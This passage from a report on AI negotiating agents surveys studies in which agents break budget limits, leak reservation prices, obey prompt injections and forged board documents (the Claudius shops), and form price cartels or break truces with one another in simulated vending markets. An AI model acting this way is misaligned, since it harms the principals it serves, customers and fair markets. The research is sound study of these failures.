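Companies that trade repeatedly can also learn about each other. An operator that discovers which model a customer uses can rent the same model and practice negotiating against it hundreds of times before the next contract. But a supplier that expects another order next month has more reason to keep the customer happy than someone making a one-off sale. The competition's score for the impression an agent leaves could therefore matter more in commodity trading, although the competition did not test whether a good impression brings in repeat business.

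*Agentic markets* describes research that evaluates models over repeated games by their regret, which is how much better the agent would have done with the best single fixed strategy in hindsight. A company with a long record of similar purchases could make a similar comparison, for example by estimating whether it would have paid less over the past year if it had replaced its language model with a simple formula that opened at $5,000 and conceded slowly. The estimate would be rough, since sellers might have responded differently to the formula.

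Professional counterparties also have other customers and suppliers. Liang and Xu set the value of a failed negotiation at zero for both sides, and a profitable deal was always possible. Their 98.9% figure therefore does not measure how often an agent would correctly refuse a deal when a competitor offered better terms or when the two sides had no bargaining zone.

A company can work out its share of the surplus in simulation, but not from live deals, where it does not know the other side's limit. Liang and Xu recommend testing the specific pair of models before letting them negotiate. For the link, the company could give a simulated operator minimum prices from $5,000 to $10,000 and run hundreds of negotiations at each. If the operator's minimum is above $9,000, the buyer's agent should walk away.

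## How can a single negotiation go wrong?

A good average can hide a few disastrous deals. Suppose the buyer of the 10-gigabit link gets an attractive rate of $6,500 for the month, then finds in the fifth week that the contract has automatically renewed for a year. The buyer now owes $78,000 for a link it no longer needs.

An agent could accept a contract with an unwanted automatic renewal clause for several reasons. The company may never have told it to refuse automatic renewal, or the agent may have ignored that instruction. The agent may also have misread the clause, or the operator's agent may have lied about it. The cause matters because a better model might read the clause correctly, but it couldn't follow an instruction it was never given. Two other failures don't produce a bad clause. The agent may reveal its reservation price and pay more than it had to, or it may keep negotiating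 until the operator has sold the capacity to someone else.

### Gaps in the instructions

A mandate whose only condition is "at most $8,000 a month" permits the renewal. Commodity buyers face the same problem with grades. Suppose a plant needs a reagent that is 98% pure, but its mandate specifies only 100 tonnes at no more than $3,300 a tonne. A supplier offers a 90% pure version at $3,000. The agent accepts and reports saving $30,000 against its ceiling. It has followed every instruction, but the plant cannot use the chemical.

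Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a type of deal that few people would have thought to rule out. An agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, and a second agent acted as its manager. An employee asked whether the shop would agree in advance on a price for onions in January. The manager proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The employee would buy the onions elsewhere, and the shop would pay the difference if the market price was higher, or receive it if the price was lower. At a market price of $0.80 a pound, the shop would have owed $60.

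Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The manager then cancelled the plan. Nobody had given the agents a rule about onions, but neither agent questioned why a snack shop should bet on onion prices.

### Broken limits

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents break limits stated clearly in their prompts. They collected the retail prices of 100 real products (vehicles, electronics and property), had GPT-4o estimate what each cost the seller, and used a random 50 in the tests. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the cost. The prompts told the buyer never to exceed its budget and the seller never to sell below cost. GPT-4o also read the messages, extracted the latest price and decided whether the buyer had accepted it. Talks that reached 30 rounds without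 a deal counted as failures.

The buyer had one of five budgets. For a Toyota Camry, one of the products, they work out as follows.

| Budget | How Zhu and colleagues set it | Amount for the Camry |
|---|---|---|
| High | 120% of retail price | $32,394 |
| Retail | Retail price | $26,995 |
| Middle | Halfway between retail price and cost | $24,295.50 |
| Wholesale | Seller's cost | $21,596 |
| Low | 80% of seller's cost | $17,276.80 |

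Each of nine models bought from and sold to all nine, including itself, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. The low budget leaves no bargaining zone, so any deal breaks at least one side's limit.

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
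| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

These averages understate the risk to a buyer with a tight budget. No model overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price, so all the breaches came from the three lower budgets. Qwen2.5-7B must have exceeded those about 20% of the time. Commodity buyers are often in this position, with a limit below the seller's list price. When Qwen2.5-7B was the seller and the buyer had the low budget, it sold below cost in almost 18.5% of cases. Even o4-mini occasionally sold at a loss to buyers with that budget, which it never did otherwise.

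The rates don't measure the size of the losses, because a deal one dollar over budget counts the same as one that is thousands of dollars over. GPT-4o may also have misread some of the talks and recorded breaches that didn't happen.

Newer models still make this kind of error. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reproduces a negotiation in which a Claude Sonnet 5 buyer accepted a price of 55 for a good worth 41.4 to it, but a safeguard blocked the trade. The agents had only coarse information, so the buyer may have misjudged the good's value rather than ignored a limit it knew. One chosen example also doesn't show how often this happens.

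A mandate limits both what the agent may pay and what it may do without asking. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in simulated negotiations over refunds, bills and sales. The agent could accept some offers alone but had to ask its simulated principal before accepting worse ones. Depending on the model, agents accepted one of these worse offers or shared a protected document without approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. For the link, one such breach would be agreeing to $8,500 without passing the deal to a person.

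The principal also tightened its limit partway through in 30% of the situations. Of the agreements that followed, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. For example, another carrier might cut its quote to $7,000 during the talks, and the company buying the link might lower its ceiling to match, but its agent might still close at $7,600.

### Settling for the first acceptable offer

An agent with a price ceiling is supposed to refuse prices above it, but may still stop bargaining too early. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, buyers with budgets at or above the retail price tended to accept as soon as they could afford the seller's price, even though they were prompted to get the lowest price possible. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the highest budget than with the lowest. Part of this gap is built in, because a buyer with the middle budget cannot afford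 the Camry in the test without a discount of at least 10%.

Microsoft researchers found a stronger form of the same habit in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which simulated a market where customers' agents looked for restaurant meals or building contractors. The agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid. Their task was to meet all of the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

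The agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time. GPT-4.1 did so least often, choosing the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13.3% of the time.

This may not have hurt the customers in that test. The three businesses were identical in a companion test of search rankings, and if they were identical here too, the first proposal was as good as the others. But the agents could not have known that without comparing the proposals. If the link's buyer asks four carriers for a price and accepts $7,900 from the quickest, it misses the $6,900 offer that arrives ten seconds later. The carriers would also learn that a fast reply wins more business than a low price.

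Giving the agents more choice made their purchases worse. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might have done better on a higher setting. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists include more unsuitable businesses, and that the agents accept early proposals from them. A purchasing manager who approves more suppliers to increase competition could therefore end up with worse deals.

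### Misreading the good or the terms

If the plant's mandate does require 98% purity and the agent buys the 90% version anyway because it overlooked the specification, the instructions are not at fault. The price makes this mistake tempting. Suppose the purer reagent costs $3,230 a tonne. Per tonne of active ingredient, the two offers cost

90% pure: $3,000 / 0.90 ≈ $3,333

98% pure: $3,230 / 0.98 ≈ $3,296

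The offer with the lower price per tonne is therefore the more expensive one, even for a plant that could use either.

Magentic Marketplace included a similar trap, in which a purchase that lacked even one required item or feature was worth nothing to the customer, however cheap it was. The stronger commercial models did better than a simple rule that chose the cheapest business with the right menu items and ignored the other requirements, so they were using more than the price. Qwen3-14B did far worse. It sometimes bought from several businesses for no clear reason, and sometimes stopped before paying for anything.

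An agent can also misjudge a good deal and turn it down. In another negotiation from *Who Should Know What?*, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller whose costs were 22.4 rejected a final offer of 26 and missed a profit of 3.6. A safeguard that blocks loss-making trades cannot prevent this, because the mistake is rejecting a profitable one.

An agent that handles many orders at once can lose track of them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how about 25 journalists at Fortune tested Vendo, a purchasing agent from the start-up Andon Labs, by sending it dozens of requests for a conference. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when it had not bought them, and then ordered everything the night before the event. An agent that made the same mistakes when buying network links could leave a data centre unconnected on the day it opens.

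### A counterparty that lies

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses describe themselves dishonestly, by claiming false credentials or popularity, spreading alarm about competitors, or planting instructions for the customer's agent to obey. The last tactic, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives both its own instructions and the other side's messages as text.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every manipulation attempt. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, though the stronger planted instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent all their payments to the business that had planted the instructions. False credentials and invented popularity also worked on the two small models.

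Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect result did not carry over to a real shop. In late 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a version of Claudius in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where it ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers in a chat channel. Joanna Stern described the experiment in the Journal, and the Greek newspaper To Vima republished her report.

The first version of Claudius, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, kept to its rules while only a few people were using it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One journalist persuaded it, after more than 140 messages, to give everything away for a day. Another cited a company rule that did not exist, and Claudius cut all its prices to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, then gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

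The second version of Claudius ran on Sonnet 4.5 and had another agent as its manager. It refused discounts for a while, until a journalist produced forged documents that appeared to come from the company's board. Claudius told its manager about the documents, the manager eventually accepted them as well, and everything was free again. The manager was a poor check because it ran on the same model as Claudius. In Anthropic's office, it had approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

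Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that Claudius started with $1,000 and could on its own spend up to $80 per purchase. That limit applied to the shop's purchases but not to its prices.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost sight of its goals as the conversation grew longer. Anthropic's Logan Graham also told Stern that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. But the journalists could also see what failed and try something else for days, whereas the dishonest businesses in Magentic Marketplace used a fixed set of claims.

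Liu's more recent tests measured several kinds of pressure separately. Planted instructions did the most damage on average, adding 16 percentage points to the share of negotiations in which the agent breached a duty to its principal. Agents obeyed these instructions in 5% to 57% of the cases where they appeared, depending on the model. False deadlines and invented legal limits made almost no difference.

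An agent may get a worse deal because of a counterparty's tone, even if the counterparty never lies. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models bargained with a program whose tone sometimes gave accurate clues to how tough it was. The tone never changed the program's prices. Every model earned less when the clues were present, by up to 6.3% of the bargaining zone, or $189 on the link, even though the clues should have helped. The researchers found that the agents conceded too much to a friendly counterparty and handled pressure badly. The loss shrank when the products were real and had known market prices, which is encouraging for commodities that have a reference price.

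### Revealing the reservation price

Some of Zhu and colleagues' buyers paid more than the retail price, even though both sides knew that price. This happened mainly to buyers with the high budget, and only with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models. In the conversations the researchers examined, the seller often asked early how much the buyer could spend. The buyer answered, and the seller then aimed for that figure even if it was above the retail price.

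Zhu and colleagues say they told buyers not to disclose their budgets unless strictly necessary, but the full prompt they print has only a vaguer rule against revealing thoughts or strategy. Some of the budget disclosures may therefore have resulted from gaps in the instructions rather than disobedience.

Liu's agents were more explicitly required to keep their limit secret, but most of them were better at staying within it than at hiding it. Depending on the model, they revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations and agreed to something worse than it in 1% to 26%. In one test, an agent using Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the model with the best overall result, revealed its limit while disputing a customer's bill with a fibre-network company. The company had offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145, and they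 settled on $145.

To measure the cost, Liu added one sentence stating the limit to the agent's first message. A simple rule-based agent that normally obtained 70% of the surplus available to it got none after the disclosure. With two small language models, the sentence lowered the share by 30 to 32 percentage points in otherwise comparable deals. On the link, that would be about $900. However, Liu deliberately scripted a ruthless counterparty that offered exactly the revealed limit and refused to move, whereas the language models in another study Liu cites often failed to exploit a limit they knew.

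An agent can reveal its limit without ever stating it. Take the patient buyer from the first table of offers, which follows the classical formula with b = 0.5 and offers $5,000, then $5,040, then $5,160. An operator that knows the formula and the ten-round deadline can write down the two increases from the opening price:

40 = (limit − 5,000) × (1/10)^(1/b)

160 = (limit − 5,000) × (2/10)^(1/b)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives 4 = 2^(1/b), so b is 0.5. Putting this into the first equation gives

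limit = 5,000 + 40 × 100 = $9,000

After three offers, the operator knows the buyer's limit exactly. It could now hold out for $8,900.

A language model is less regular than this, but its offers still follow a pattern. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying health insurance with a secret budget of $3,000. The agent makes large concessions at first, then smaller ones as it nears the budget, so the insurer can guess where it will stop. Rani's proposed defence, which adds controlled randomness to the offers, made such guesses 43% to 50% less accurate without worsening the agent's results.

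### Talks that never end

Suppose the operator says its lowest price is $6,000, and the buyer can pay at most $5,500. The buyer should leave and try another carrier. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, many of the weaker buyers instead kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its minimum, until they reached the 30-round limit. Qwen2.5-7B did this most, especially with a low budget.

Prolonging hopeless talks adds little to the cost of messages, but the delay may leave the buyer with a more expensive deal. A buyer that needs the link on Monday and spends the weekend on such talks has to take whatever another operator is still offering.

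In Project Vend, Claudius and its manager sometimes talked to each other through the night, with no deal to close and nothing to make them stop. The longest conversation in the project lasted almost 13 hours and ended with the two congratulating each other about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic says that firmer prompts eventually fixed the problem.

An agent can also fail by giving up too easily. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini reached only 52% of the possible deals, while the newer models all reached at least 95%.

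### Would better models solve the problem?

Some of these failures are already less common in newer models. Nobody seems to have repeated the Risky Game with the latest models, but Zhang and colleagues ran similar tests on 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A third of the negotiations had no bargaining zone, meaning no deal could satisfy both sides' limits. Twelve of the models never agreed to a deal in those cases, and the other agreed to one in 600 attempts. Serious rule violations, such as offering a price beyond the agent's own limit, occurred in at most 2.1% of any model's negotiations. The leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI committed none.

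This is partly because an agent only had to compare one price with one stated limit to avoid these errors. Even GPT-4o-mini, by far the oldest of the 13, had a perfect record on both counts. An agent that never pays more than $9,000 for a simple link could still lose money on a contract with a volume discount, a setup fee and a penalty for leaving early.

In the Risky Game, models that bargained better also tended to have fewer failures of all kinds. The correlation was −0.67, but with only six models, one that strong would appear by chance about one time in seven.

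Disclosure is harder to link to capability. Of the models Liu tested, only the two smallest broke their principal's limit in more than 6% of negotiations, but some of the larger ones often revealed it. Nemotron-3.5-30B did so 80% of the time and Qwen3.5-35B 52%, while the similarly sized Gemma-4-26B did so 2% of the time. No trend with size was statistically significant, so the way a developer trains a model may matter more. These results may overstate how often the best agents fail, because Liu tested no leading commercial models and limited or switched off reasoning in the models tested.

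Better models can also make a leak more costly. A seller's agent that fails to exploit a buyer's revealed limit today may succeed after its next upgrade, even if the buyer's agent is no more careless.

Deception has the same problem, since both sides can use the same technology. In the Fortune test, an editor had Claude write a fake letter on hotel stationery, naming senior staff, to make a request look official. Vendo rejected it, an improvement on the newsroom shop, but the newsroom shop had faced three weeks of attempts by 70 people, and this was a single letter. The claim that agents now run such shops about as well as humans comes from Andon Labs' chief executive.

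An agent can sometimes make up for missing instructions with general knowledge. The agents in the onion case may well have had the law in their training data but failed to think of it, and a better model might have thought of it. A better model might also notice an automatic renewal and ask whether the company wants one. But it cannot work out from general knowledge whether a particular plant can run on 90% pure reagent. It has to ask, and somebody at the plant has to answer before the supplier's offer expires.

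## Could negotiating agents distort a market's prices?

A buyer's agent can follow its mandate, read every clause correctly and keep its limit secret, and still overpay because all the sellers charge too much. Sellers can keep prices high by agreeing on them, which is a crime in many countries. They can also do it without an agreement, if each charges a high price because it expects the others to do the same. Economists call this tacit collusion, and they worried about it long before software set prices. Language models have produced something very like it in simulated markets, but the best evidence from a real market concerns older software.

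### How a high price holds without an agreement

Suppose two operators sell 10-gigabit links between two data centres. Each month, ten customers rent one link each, and supplying a link costs either operator $6,000. If both operators charge $8,500, they get five customers each. If one drops its price to $8,400, it gets all ten customers for a month, but then its rival retaliates and both end up charging $6,500.

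| | Price | Links sold | Operator's monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the price high | $8,500 | 5 | $12,500 |
| One undercuts the other | $8,400 | 10 | $24,000 |
| After retaliation | $6,500 | 5 | $2,500 |

Undercutting brings in an extra $11,500 once and then costs $10,000 a month. Whether it pays depends on the operator's discount factor, here the value today of a dollar received next month. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the lowest discount factor at which the high price holds:

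(profit from undercutting − profit at high price) / (profit from undercutting − profit after retaliation)

= (24,000 − 12,500) / (24,000 − 2,500) ≈ 0.53

If a dollar next month is worth more than about 53 cents today, neither operator gains by undercutting. Nearly every company values next month's dollar above that. The formula assumes a price war that never ends, but a shorter one would deter patient operators, since two months at $6,500 would already cost more than the $11,500.

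The calculation shows only that a high price can last once the operators have reached it. Charging $6,500 every month would be just as stable. Human sellers who are not allowed to discuss prices often fail to move from the low price to the high one, so the experiments test whether software can.

### Learning algorithms and petrol stations

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that fairly simple programs can learn to distort prices by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation, tries prices partly at random, and updates the scores based on the resulting profits. They competed in a simulated market and exchanged no messages, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. After a price cut, they went through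 a period of punishment, then gradually returned to high prices.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. There was no public list of stations using the software, so they inferred which ones did from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises their finding that margins in places with two competing stations rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. If the software had merely been better at predicting demand, a single adopter should have benefited too.

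The finding still depends on a guess about who used the software, and it does not show what the programs did. Petrol is also an unusually transparent market. German stations must report price changes to a public database, so a rival's software can detect a cut within minutes, whereas contracts for chemicals and network links are usually private.

### Language models that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Two agents each set one firm's price for 300 rounds. They saw up to 100 rounds of past prices, their own sales and profits, and notes they had written for themselves. Their prompts included an instruction to maximise long-run profit, but no mention of collusion and no detailed account of how customers would respond to prices. Each unit cost 1 to make. The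 competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92.

The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. The first reminded the agents that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, and the average price was still 1.69. Prices were higher with the second prompt, which repeated that the agents should not undermine profitability. They sometimes exceeded 1.92, and combined profits came close to the monopolist's. When Fish and colleagues reran the test with the second prompt and GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, 22% above the competitive level.

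Researchers also tested whether the agents' notes affected their prices. They rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's notes with a warning to avoid price wars, and let it choose its price again. The price rose by about 5% of the monopolist's markup. Notes about undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount. The notes therefore partly determined the agents' prices, though only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

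Models differ widely in this behaviour. Lee placed four sellers in a similar market for 200 rounds, using the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI with their reasoning turned down or off. Four Claude agents together captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competition, four Gemini agents 72%, and four DeepSeek agents 24%. The GPT agents captured none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level, which reduced their sales and profits and was no better for customers.

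Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up the products. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had two firms decide each round how much to produce of two commodities. In their main setting, each firm could make one commodity at a cost of 40 and the other at 50. The price of each commodity depended on the total quantity:

price = 100 − quantity / 2

If both firms compete in both markets, this formula gives a price of about 63. A single firm with a cost of 40 would charge 70. Lin and colleagues tested six models over 50 rounds, always pairing a model with a copy of itself and allowing no messages. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only supplier of one commodity, and customers' gains from buying fell to about 73% of the competitive level, compared with 67% under full monopoly. Firms that had left a market did not return, although returning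 would have been profitable in the short run.

Specialisation alone is weak evidence of collusion, because it is efficient for each firm to concentrate on what it makes more cheaply. A loss to customers is better evidence, and only a few of the models restricted output enough to cause one. Still, two network operators could do much the same by staying off each other's routes. A buyer's agent would then receive one quote where it expected two, and the price history would not show why.

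### Would it happen outside a simulation?

A long-standing objection is that Q-learning programs need so many rounds of costly mistakes that a company would abandon them before they learned to collude. Language models arrive already trained, and in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, two patient agents running on an open model derived from DeepSeek-R1 settled on a price 22% above the competitive one after 195 rounds on average. The time this takes depends on how often prices change. 195 rounds take about eight days at one price an hour but 16 years at one contract a month, by which time the market will have changed many times. Collusion is therefore a greater danger with an operator that reprices its network continuously, as Janz and colleagues proposed, than with a mine selling reagent by the quarter.

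Critics also say the simulated markets are too simple. Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand and gave one firm a better product, and prices stayed above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues found that the price premium was more fragile when the sellers differed. It fell from 22% to 10% when one agent's prompt made it consider only the current round. When a language model that took future rounds into account faced a Q-learning program, the model never settled on a price, and the premium was between 2% and 8%.

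More sellers should make collusion harder. Keppo and colleagues report price premiums of 36% with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five, but they measure all of these against 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. Lee calculates a competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers facing the same demand. The four agents' average price of 1.63 is about 23% above that, so the fourth seller helped customers less than one would infer from the published 11%. Four agents did take far longer to settle, 542 rounds on average, and five agents never settled within the 1,000 rounds allowed.

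The prompts may also have pushed the agents towards high prices, for example by telling them to avoid "actions which undermine profitability". Fish and colleagues' comparison of prompts shows that such wording matters. However, prices exceeded the competitive level even with the prompt that drew attention to undercutting. Telling agents that early profits are better than late ones, which should make them less patient, barely changed the average price. Lee's prompt was even plainer. Real companies will probably tell their agents to maximise profit too, so the wording of the prompts is a poor reason to dismiss the results, although it does cast doubt on any exact percentage.

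Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that an average price does not show why sellers charge too much. In the example of the two operators, fear of retaliation keeps the price at $8,500, but a program that misunderstands the market could produce the same average. To distinguish the two, Tran and Yu copy a running simulation, force one seller to cut its price in the copy, and compare the rival's next move in the two versions. A rival that only maximised its current profit would cut its own price by 29% to 44% as much, so only a larger cut counts as punishment.

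Tran and Yu's test flagged the Q-learning programs, which answered a price cut with one 1.3 times as large. Of the nine language-model agents that had only received a prompt, only GPT-5.2 punished a cut. It matched the cut in full, but its prices looked like a cartel's in only two of eight sessions. Qwen3-8B charged well above the monopoly price, but when Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, its price moved to about the monopoly level. Changing the currency unit should make no difference, so the model was probably reacting to the numbers themselves.

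Inflated prices harm customers whether or not sellers punish each other for discounting, but the remedies differ. If nobody punishes price cuts, a single seller that undercuts the others can keep the business it wins, and a buyer may find one by asking for more quotes. High prices are harder to break when other sellers punish any seller that discounts.

Further training could turn an agent that prices competitively into one that keeps prices high, or the reverse. Tran and Yu trained a very small model, with 600 million parameters, by rewarding profit. Its price fell to about the competitive level when it trained against copies of itself, but it learned to keep prices near the monopoly level when it trained against a rival that copied its last price. When the rival repeatedly undercut it, the model learned to match the cuts, and in four of nine training runs the agents sustained high prices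 that they could enforce, though only weakly. An operator that trains its agent against a competitor's known habits might accidentally teach it to keep prices high.

### Agents that can write to each other

In most of these experiments the sellers could communicate only through prices. But Andon Labs, the start-up behind the office shops, lets sellers send emails in some of its simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the basic test, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. In a competitive version called Arena, several models run machines in the same place.

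Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel in Arena, after which bottled water went up to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often than earlier models. Claude Fable 5 reversed that improvement. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but a larger share of its emails also concerned coordination.

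In a test this summer, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 emailed one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes one deal in which the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also proposed price floors after recognising that fixing prices could break US antitrust law.

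These agents plainly made agreements, so there is little doubt that the high prices reflect collusion. The broken truces suggest that the cartels were unstable, which gives customers some protection. But the agents were judged only on the money they had at the end, and nobody was checking their emails. The results are a warning about what agents may try under those conditions, but weak evidence of how often a company's supervised agent would do the same.

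Telling an agent not to collude may do little to prevent collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on the two-commodity market and reports 90 runs under each of three conditions. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44.4% with a written prohibition and 5.6% when an outside system monitored the agents and imposed penalties. But Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to a prompt telling it to avoid collusion, so the effect of a prohibition may depend on the model and the wording.

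### Do private deals make collusion harder?

Bilateral bargaining hides the information that a punishing seller needs. If an operator quietly gives one customer a lower price, its rival may never find out. Keppo and colleagues add the chance of detection to their formula. In the example, the lowest discount factor at which $8,500 holds becomes

11,500 / (11,500 + chance of detection × 10,000)

If a price cut is certain to be detected, an operator will hold the price only if it values next month's dollar at 53 cents or more, as before. If the chance of detection is 10%, the minimum rises to 92 cents. An operator that values next month's dollar at 99 cents would still hold the price if the chance were just over 1%, provided the resulting price war lasted for ever. If the war lasted a year, the chance would have to be about 10%. Secrecy therefore helps buyers most when sellers expect any retaliation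 to be short.

In the closest experiment, Keppo and colleagues let only one of the two agents see its rival's past prices, and the premium fell from 22% to 7%. They did not test a market in which neither agent could see the other's prices. Lin and colleagues cite work in which Q-learning programs colluded without seeing each other's prices, presumably because a seller can learn something from its own sales. For example, an operator that normally has five customers and suddenly has none can guess that a rival has undercut it.

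Buyers also spread the information. Showing one carrier's $7,600 quote to another is sensible bargaining, but it also reveals the first carrier's discount. A human buyer might do this a few times a year, while an agent could do it with four carriers in every negotiation. A carrier could also pose as a customer to collect its rivals' quotes. Competing carriers can pass information directly too, because they regularly buy capacity from one another and their agents have a legitimate reason to talk.

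If many sellers use the same language model, they might choose similar prices without communicating. Lee's experiments give only limited support to the idea that mixing models would prevent this. On average, markets with two or four models were no less collusive than markets with one. Only the market with all four was clearly less collusive than the single-model average. Adding Gemini, which opened at the highest price, tended to raise collusion. Gemini earned the least of the three models that colluded, because the others priced a few cents below it and it responded to only about one in five new undercuts.

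Buyers did not benefit when sellers used language models of different sizes. When Keppo and colleagues paired a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, the larger led, the smaller followed, and the premium was 21%. Buyers may be better protected when sellers use different kinds of software, such as a language model and a Q-learning program.

Sharing a supplier is more dangerous if the supplier also pools its customers' private data. Two operators that rent the same model may reason alike, but neither learns the other's prices from it. If one vendor runs both operators' negotiating agents and trains them on last week's accepted quotes from both, each operator benefits from knowing what its rival charged, and the secrecy of bilateral deals protects only the sellers.

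Buyers' agents can collude too. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. The highest bidder won and paid what it bid. Competition should push the price almost to the item's full value. When the researchers stressed in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments, each agent's profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value. When they stressed that higher bids win more often, it averaged 0.6%. A company that auctions spare network capacity to a few regular buyers could lose money this way.

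### Moving a reference price

A reference price would help an agent recognise an inflated quote, if the reference is sound. Exchanges can publish the prices of trades, but many chemicals, fertilisers and fuels are sold privately. Specialist publishers, called price-reporting agencies, contact buyers and sellers and collect details of completed deals, bids and offers. Their staff discard reports that look unreliable, adjust for grade and place of delivery, and publish a price or a range. Reporting is often voluntary, and a quiet market may produce only a few deals a week. Many long-term contracts base their price on the published figure, for example "last month's average plus $10 a tonne".

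A company that has agreed to trade at an average of reported prices has a reason to distort the reports. Suppose an agency averages the prices of five fertiliser deals, each for 1,000 tonnes at $400 a tonne. A producer has separately sold 50,000 tonnes at the agency's average price. If the producer buys the 1,000 tonnes in one of the five deals at $430 a tonne instead, the average rises to $406. The producer overpays by $30,000 on that purchase but receives an extra $300,000 for the 50,000 tonnes it sold.

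People have distorted market prices without AI. In 2022 the commodity trader Glencore pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to manipulate fuel-oil prices published by Platts, a price-reporting agency. When Glencore was due to buy at the published price, its traders posted offers to sell during the daily period Platts used to assess the price, to push it down. Some energy traders in Enron's era used a cruder method, reporting natural-gas deals that had never taken place.

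A negotiating agent could find the fertiliser trade without being told to manipulate the market. It would need only a goal of maximising the company's total profit and access to both the small purchase and the large contract. Agents can also issue large numbers of bids and offers at almost no cost, which is a problem for an agency that counts quotes as well as deals. There seems to be no known case of a language model moving a commodity benchmark, so the risk is plausible but its frequency has not been measured. Using the median, the middle of the five prices, would have kept the reference at $400 despite the overpriced deal.

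The median offers less protection when agents all copy the reference price. Suppose every agent gives 80% weight to last week's figure and 20% to its own estimate of what the fertiliser is worth. A new mine then opens, and the right price falls from $400 to $350. After four weeks the reference is still

350 + 50 × 0.8⁴ ≈ $370

Buyers overpay by $20 a tonne that week, although nobody has lied or colluded and each agent can truthfully report that it paid the market price. The error shrinks with time, but it would persist if the agents relied only on the published price. Some of them have to examine production costs, stocks or competing offers, or the published price will eventually reflect little except earlier published prices.

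### What the law forbids

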